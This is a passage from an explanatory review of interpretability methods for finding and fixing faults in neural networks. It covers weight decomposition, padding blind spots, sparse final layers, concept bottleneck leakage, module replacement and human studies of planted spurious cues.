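The low overlap on DBPedia is also weaker evidence of modules than it seems. Each component keeps half of the units. Two random halves would share a quarter of all units and together cover three quarters, giving an overlap of 0.33. The largest overlap in BERT was 0.36, so the components share about as many units as unrelated halves would. Each class may have its own units, or the network may have so many spare units that many different halves would work. Learning several masks for the same class from different starting points would help distinguish these explanations. If those masks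 overlapped no more than masks for different classes, the division would reflect spare capacity rather than specialisation.

Failing this test doesn't rule out modules either, because the masks keep or remove whole neurons and channels, so they can't find a division along rotated axes like those in the tanh networks.

### Taking the weights apart

In May 2026, researchers working with the interpretability company Goodfire published a method that doesn't require modules to match neurons, or an investigator to name their functions first. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divided up a transformer with 67 million parameters, four layers and six attention heads per layer. They wrote each grid of weights as a sum of simple pieces,

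W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …,

and accounted for the small difference separately. Each piece, or subcomponent, measures the activity along one direction v and writes the result along another direction u. With v = (1, 1, 0) and u = (2, 0), for instance, it adds the first two inputs, ignores the third and sends twice the sum to the first output.

There are infinitely many ways to write a grid as such a sum. Training favors one in which the model needs as few subcomponents as possible at each position in a text. A second network estimates which subcomponents are needed at each position, and the method wholly or partly disables the others. If the output changes, either the division into subcomponents or the estimate is wrong.

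Disabling all the supposedly irrelevant subcomponents at once could hide errors that cancel out, so the method tries many combinations. Braun and colleagues also use an adversary, an optimisation process that searches for the combination whose removal does the most damage.

About 10,000 subcomponents were in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each position. When the team made up to four times as many subcomponents available as in the main run, the number in use hardly grew. This is some evidence that the method isn't simply creating narrower and narrower parts.

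The parts often didn't correspond to individual attention heads. One head in the second layer directs much of its attention to the preceding word piece, and a researcher might call it the "previous-token head". In the decomposition, this behaviour comes from a pair of subcomponents with substantial weights in several heads. When the team disabled one of the pair, attention to recent word pieces fell sharply, while disabling other subcomponents of the same kind had little effect. The same head also helped find earlier punctuation and line breaks, a behaviour spread over most heads in the layer.

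Each subcomponent lies within one weight matrix, so it can't span layers on its own. To find larger parts, the team grouped subcomponents that tend to matter at the same positions in the text. One group, which responds to opening angle brackets, has members in two layers. However, the grouping method, which the team didn't tune carefully, misses subcomponents that work together at different positions.

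Tests with the adversary also showed how misleading a small circuit can be. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 as the next word. A search without the adversary found six subcomponents that raised this to 0.895 when the others were off. They suggested a plausible explanation, in which one path carries the information that a princess is female and another detects that a pronoun may follow "lost". But when the adversary could switch some of the other subcomponents back on, the probability fell below 0.0005. Including the adversary in the search produced a circuit of 150 subcomponents, and the adversary could still lower the probability to 0.443. Braun and colleagues expect the same problem in most work that finds subnetworks with learned masks.

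Their own decomposition also has limits. When the model runs with only the subcomponents marked as important, it predicts text about as well as the original model did roughly a tenth of the way through training. A longer adversarial search can also make the output almost unrelated to the original model's output.

To test whether people could use these parts, the team edited by hand a subcomponent that responds to the first character of an emoticon. They changed its output direction so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, with some side effects on other text. A conventional small adjustment to the same grid of weights, trained on 947 examples, achieved the same change with fewer side effects. One trained on ten examples had fewer side effects on nearby text but more elsewhere. The team picked emoticons because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents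 devoted to them, so other behaviours may be harder to edit this way.

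## Finding and fixing faults

The emoticon edit changed a behaviour that was working as intended, whereas debugging starts with an error. Someone has to notice the error, find its cause and correct it without creating new ones. Readable parts might help with each step, but a person could understand many parts of a network and still miss the fault.

Faults can arise in different places, and different kinds of structure could expose them.

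| Where the fault arises | Example | What might expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | A border of zeros that hides objects in part of an image | Knowing how the component works |
| Data | A hospital tag that appears on the X-rays of only one class | A named concept or a sparse final layer, if it makes the cue visible |
| Learned function | A method of counting that fails on long lists | A small circuit, or a module whose output people can check |

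The categories overlap because a network trained on faulty data usually learns a faulty function, as the pneumonia model did. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) adds a category for faults in the input at the time of use, such as a picture unlike anything in the training data.

### Padding that hides traffic lights

In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) traced a traffic-light detector's failure to the border of zeros that engineers often add around an image before a convolution. The detector gave a small but visible light a high score in one frame of a road scene and missed it in the next, although the picture had only shifted slightly up or down.

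To find the cause, the team gave the network an image in which every value was zero. Such an image has no features, so any pattern in the network's activity had to come from the network itself. Small deviations appeared along the borders after the second layer, grew thicker in later layers and eventually spread inwards. They made the detector more likely to classify one band near the top of the image as background. In one example, a clearly visible light inside the band scored only 7 percent, but moving the picture up or down made it detectable again.

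Filling the border with mirrored pixels instead of zeros removed the blind spot. A follow-up paper, *Debugging the Internals of Convolutional Networks* (Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2021), reports that this raised the detector's average precision from 49.58 to 57 percent.

Zeros cause another problem in layers that shrink an image by moving the filter two pixels at a time. Suppose a row has 8 pixels and a zero at each end, which makes 10 positions. A filter three positions wide covers positions 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 7 and 7 to 9, so it uses the zero on the left but never the one on the right. With 9 pixels there are 11 positions, and the filter reaches both zeros. For a layer like this, the padding is even only if

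input width = 2 × output width − 1,

which means that the input width must be odd. For a network with five such layers, the width of the original image must be one more than a multiple of 32. The usual size for ImageNet pictures is 224 by 224 pixels, and 224 is exactly 32 × 7, so the padding is uneven at all five layers. A width of 225 solves the problem.

The uneven padding also affects what the network learns. In a ResNet-50 trained on 224-pixel images, Alsallakh and colleagues found too many zeros at the top and left of the patches entering the affected layers, and the average filters in those layers were similarly lopsided. Both asymmetries disappeared with 225-pixel images, so the lopsided filters reflected the padding rather than knowledge about objects. Retraining with the extra pixels raised the accuracy of five networks by 0.30 to 0.61 percentage points, even though those pixels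 contained no image information.

This is the clearest case in which understanding how a component works is enough to explain and correct a fault. Anyone who knows the filter's width, its step and the image size can predict the uneven padding before training. The blind spot was harder to predict because it also depended on how the trained detector weighted its features. Lopsided filters can have other causes, such as the vertical strokes in handwriting, so investigators may still have to check the data.

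Padding can also mislead people who study a network's internal activity. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) describes a group of units that responded strongly to every stimulus. The researchers traced these responses to padding at the edges of the feature maps, and the group disappeared when they sampled only from the central regions.

### Reading a sparse final layer

For faults that a network learns, knowledge of the design is less useful, and people need some way to see what the network relies on. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, changed only the final layer, which scores each class by adding up features from the layer before. They froze the rest of the network and retrained the final layer with a penalty that combines the squared and L1 penalties:

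λ[(1 − α) · ½Σᵢ wᵢ² + αΣᵢ |wᵢ|].

An ordinary ImageNet network uses 2,048 features for each class, but a sparse final layer was fairly accurate with about 20. The table shows accuracy when the final layer could use all its features, only those with the largest weights, or only the rest. The largest-weight group had ten features for ImageNet and five for a language model that classified sentences as positive or negative.

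| Final layer | All features | Largest only | All the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, dense | 74.03% | 58.46% | 55.22% |
| ImageNet, sparse | 72.24% | 69.78% | 10.84% |
| Sentiment, dense | 91.51% | 53.10% | 91.28% |
| Sentiment, sparse | 90.37% | 90.37% | 50.92% |

The dense sentiment model did just as well without its five largest features, so someone studying them would have learned almost nothing about its predictions. In the sparse model, the five largest features accounted for all of the accuracy.

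The team then tested whether people could use the features. Participants saw pictures illustrating five features that a final layer used for a class, along with their weights but not the class name. They had to choose which of three photographs the network would score highest for that class. They were right 63 percent of the time with the sparse layer and 36 percent with the dense one, compared with 33 percent expected from guessing. The paper's main feature pictures come from networks trained to resist deliberately misleading changes to their input, because pictures from ordinary networks are often hard to read. The advantage might therefore be smaller in an ordinary network.

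A sparse final layer also revealed a fault in a model that classifies comments as toxic. Earlier researchers had trained the model to stop treating words for religions, nationalities and sexual identities as signs of toxicity. Wong and colleagues found that it now treated them as strong evidence against toxicity. When they added the word "christianity" to the end of toxic comments, the sparse version changed its answer to non-toxic 74.4 percent of the time. The original dense version did so 62.2 percent of the time, so it had the fault too. However, the earlier work on identity words had given the team some idea of where to look.

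For the image network, participants looked at photographs that strongly activated a feature and described what they had in common. Their descriptions revealed, for example, that the network associated chain-link fences with baseball players and water with snorkels. When the researchers added a fence or water to other pictures, the sparse version changed its answer accordingly.

For more than 30 percent of the sparse version's errors on ImageNet, setting a single feature to zero corrected the answer. When participants were shown one of these misclassified pictures and the feature behind the error, they agreed about 71 percent of the time that the feature matched something in the picture, compared with 17 percent for randomly chosen features. These features help explain individual errors, but setting one to zero for every picture could make the network misclassify pictures it gets right because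 of that feature. Wong and colleagues suggest using the explanation to improve the training data instead. If a network recognises maracas by their red tips, for example, one could add pictures of maracas without red tips.

This is close to a matched comparison, since the two versions share every earlier layer and have similar accuracy. It is good evidence that a sparse final layer helps people see what a network relies on. But the researchers didn't plant known faults, so the results don't show how many faults people would miss.

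### A counting fault predicted from a circuit

A small circuit can help people predict errors before anyone has seen them. One of the sparse transformers that Gao and colleagues trained on Python code has to close a flat list with one bracket and a nested list with two, and it uses a three-step circuit for this task.

1. Each opening bracket activates a detector.
2. An attention head spreads its attention evenly over the preceding text, so it calculates the detector's average. The model uses this average as a measure of nesting depth.
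3. A second attention head becomes active if the average is above a threshold, and the model then closes two brackets.

Suppose the detector is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15. In a text of ten pieces, a flat list with one opening bracket gives an average of 0.1, and a nested list with two gives 0.2, so the model closes both correctly. But if the nested list is 40 pieces long, the average falls to 2/40, or 0.05, and the model closes only one bracket. An unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a flat list could raise the average above the threshold, causing the model to close one bracket too many.

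When the researchers tested both predictions, the model made the expected mistakes. They tested long lists on the full model, not just the circuit, and the errors closely followed the activity of the channel that carries the average. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists.

These tests support the explanation more strongly than the circuit's small size does, because the explanation predicted what the whole network would do on new inputs. The dense models may calculate a similar average, but their errors alone don't prove it, since other methods of counting could also fail on long lists.

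The architecture helps explain why this fault is easy to learn. An attention head's shares add up to 1, so a head that attends evenly to everything produces an average rather than a count. But nobody could have predicted from the design that this model would use an average to measure depth. Gao and colleagues expect that the circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task, because its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network. Testing long lists would also have revealed the fault, although the circuit gave a reason to try them and explained the result.

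### Correcting a concept

Concept bottleneck models, which base their answers on named concepts, let a person correct an intermediate step directly. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained one to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from ten features that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint. If a radiologist sees that the model has mistaken a mark on the image for a bone spur, they can change that value and the model will recalculate the grade.

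The bottleneck didn't reduce accuracy on this task. On a scale from 0 to 3, the typical error was 0.418 for the best concept models and 0.441 for an ordinary network. Replacing two estimated concepts with their true values reduced the error to about 0.3. On the task of identifying 200 species of bird, the best concept model, which used 112 attributes, was slightly less accurate than an ordinary network. It misidentified 19.9 percent of pictures, compared with 17.5 percent for the ordinary network. Correcting several groups of attributes substantially improved accuracy here too.

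These corrections came from the labels in the data, not from people using the model, so the tests don't account for mistakes people might make when correcting it. A correction also fixes only one prediction and leaves the weights unchanged, so the model may repeat the mistake on the next X-ray.

Named concepts can also reduce a network's reliance on a misleading cue. Koh and colleagues trained networks on images in which each bird species had its own kind of background, then shuffled the backgrounds. After the shuffle, the ordinary network misidentified 62.7 percent of the birds, compared with 48.2 to 49.6 percent for the concept models. Attributes such as wing colour occur in several species, and therefore on several backgrounds, so a background is a less useful clue to an attribute than to a species. The benefit would be smaller if the attributes were also associated with particular backgrounds.

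Corrections don't always help. When training gave little weight to the concept labels, replacing the X-ray model's estimates with the true values made its grades slightly worse. The final part of the network evidently relied on information in the estimates other than the concepts they were supposed to represent.

### Concepts that carry other information

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed how much other information a concept can carry. They trained a network to estimate the probability that a handwritten digit was a 4 and the probability that it was a 5, using pictures that included neither. They then trained a second network to predict from those two probabilities whether the digit was odd or even. The true concept labels couldn't help with this, because none of the digits was a 4 or a 5. The second network was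 still right 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

This is possible because the probabilities reflect how much a picture resembles a 4 or a 5. For example, a 9 might get a 3 percent chance of being a 4, and a 0 might get a 0.1 percent chance. Both probabilities round to "not a 4", but their exact values help tell the two digits apart. Researchers call this leakage, and it occurred even though the first network was trained without any information about the odd-or-even task.

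Leakage can also make up for a missing concept. In another test, the answer was yes if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only the first two. If one of these was positive and the other negative, the answer depended on the third number, which can't be inferred from the true concept labels. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a network given the true concept labels scored 0.875. The concept model scored 0.999, so its values for the first two concepts must have carried information about the third number.

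Replacing those values with the true ones would delete the extra information, which could make a correct prediction wrong. Anyone who thought the two named concepts explained the original answer would also have been mistaken.

Rounding each concept to yes or no reduces leakage but doesn't reliably prevent it, because a large enough set of yes-or-no answers can still describe an image in detail. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead uses training penalties that limit the extra information. In simulated corrections, its models' accuracy rose steadily with each group of concepts corrected. Models with yes-or-no concepts started with far lower accuracy and improved more slowly when only a few concepts were corrected.

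The amount of leakage varies between designs. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) found no sign of it in its own model but strong leakage in another, whose final part could get information about the class from the exact strength of each concept.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is useful. In this account, a concept leaks information about the task if

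I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another, Y is the correct answer, Cᵢ is the true concept and Ĉᵢ is the network's representation of it. Lists of concepts are rarely complete, so a model without leakage may be inaccurate. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes training models to give the right answer after people have corrected every concept, so that leakage doesn't interfere with corrections.

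That could preserve both accuracy and the ability to correct a prediction, but the concepts still wouldn't fully explain the model's predictions. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model can fully explain its predictions with an incomplete list. But leakage can still make debugging harder, because it can hide a missing concept until the model is used on unfamiliar data. Without leakage, the missing concept is likely to cause low accuracy, which warns people that something is wrong. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest checking for this by comparing the model's accuracy when it uses exact concept values with its accuracy when those values are rounded. A large difference may mean that the list needs different or more precise concepts.

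### Replacing a module

If a fault lies in one module, it may be possible to replace only that module. In *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules*, Pan and Rajan (2021) tried to make this possible for ordinary image classifiers by splitting a trained network into one module per class.

To make a module for cats, for example, they record which units are active for pictures of cats and remove the units that are never active. The remaining network would tend to call everything a cat, so they restore some of the units that respond to other classes. They then combine the outputs for all the other classes into a single "not a cat" output. To classify a picture, they run every module and compare the results.

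Across nine combinations of network and dataset, the modules together were on average 1.77 percentage points less accurate than the original networks. The loss ranged from 0.1 points for one network to 6.7 for another. When Pan and Rajan built new classifiers by reusing or replacing modules, the average loss of accuracy was between 0.5 and 2.3 percent. *Reusing Convolutional Neural Network Models through Modularization and Composition* (2023) develops other ways to divide convolutional networks into modules and uses the modules to build more accurate classifiers.

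Pan and Rajan's motivating example is Google's photo app, which labelled a Black woman as a gorilla. Google suppressed the label, which prevented the output but didn't correct the network. Pan and Rajan suggest training a small new network on people and gorillas, checking that it doesn't make this error, and using its gorilla module to replace the faulty one. But this only illustrates how replacement could work, and average accuracy afterwards doesn't show whether a particular error is gone.

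The modules also overlap substantially. On average, a module's overlap with the complete network was 0.63, where 1 would mean that they were identical. If each of two modules contains 63 percent of the network, they must share at least 26 percent of it. A fault in that shared part would remain in the other module after one was replaced. Lee and colleagues found that a divided network can differ from the original on difficult cases, so replacing a module calls for tests on those cases as well as on the original error.

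### Whether people find planted faults

In most of these examples, researchers already had an error to explain or some idea of what to look for. By planting faults, researchers can test how people do without such help. In a 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs, using pictures with every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network learned the backgrounds so well that it could tell sky from bamboo 97 percent of the time with no animal present. Methods that highlight important pixels did point to the background.

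People made limited use of this information. Fifty-four participants acted as quality testers and rated whether a company should sell dog-breed classifiers, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). With three highlighting methods, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a normal model, and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on image backgrounds. Most participants noticed that the highlighting was in the wrong place, but some still recommended the faulty model. Participants firmly rejected a model trained with wrong labels, but mainly because they could see that its answers were wrong.

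In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) made the task harder by not telling some people what to look for. They added a cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to pictures from a single class. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to other pictures made it choose that class more than 85 percent of the time.

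When the researchers knew about a visible cue and examined pictures that contained it, the highlighting usually marked it. On pictures without the cue, the highlighting didn't clearly reveal that the model was faulty. The methods also gave false alarms, often highlighting the tag even when the model ignored it. They had trouble with the blurred background even when the researchers knew about it.

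In an experiment with 200 participants, half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, some received a warning about possible misleading cues. The table gives their median ratings on the same 1-to-5 scale.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted pixels | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
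| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

People clearly rejected the faulty model only when they had been warned and were shown the importance of named concepts. Measuring that importance tests whether an answer depends on a concept someone has chosen, so it can reveal reliance on a hospital tag only if someone thinks to test for tags. Concept bottleneck models have a similar limitation, since a tag that isn't on the model's list of concepts can still influence the concepts that are.

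*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure how well explanations reveal unknown cues, and argues that some explanations may reveal them effectively. The experiments with people are still a reason for caution, because even when an explanation contains evidence of a fault, readers may overlook that evidence or not know how to interpret it.

Adebayo and colleagues compared ways of explaining ordinary networks, not networks designed to be easier to understand, so their results don't show whether a different architecture would have helped. Wong and colleagues compared a sparse final layer with a dense one but didn't ask people to find planted faults. The studies of concept models compared several designs but used labels in place of human investigators. None of these experiments had people find and repair the same hidden fault in equally accurate networks that differed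 in one component.
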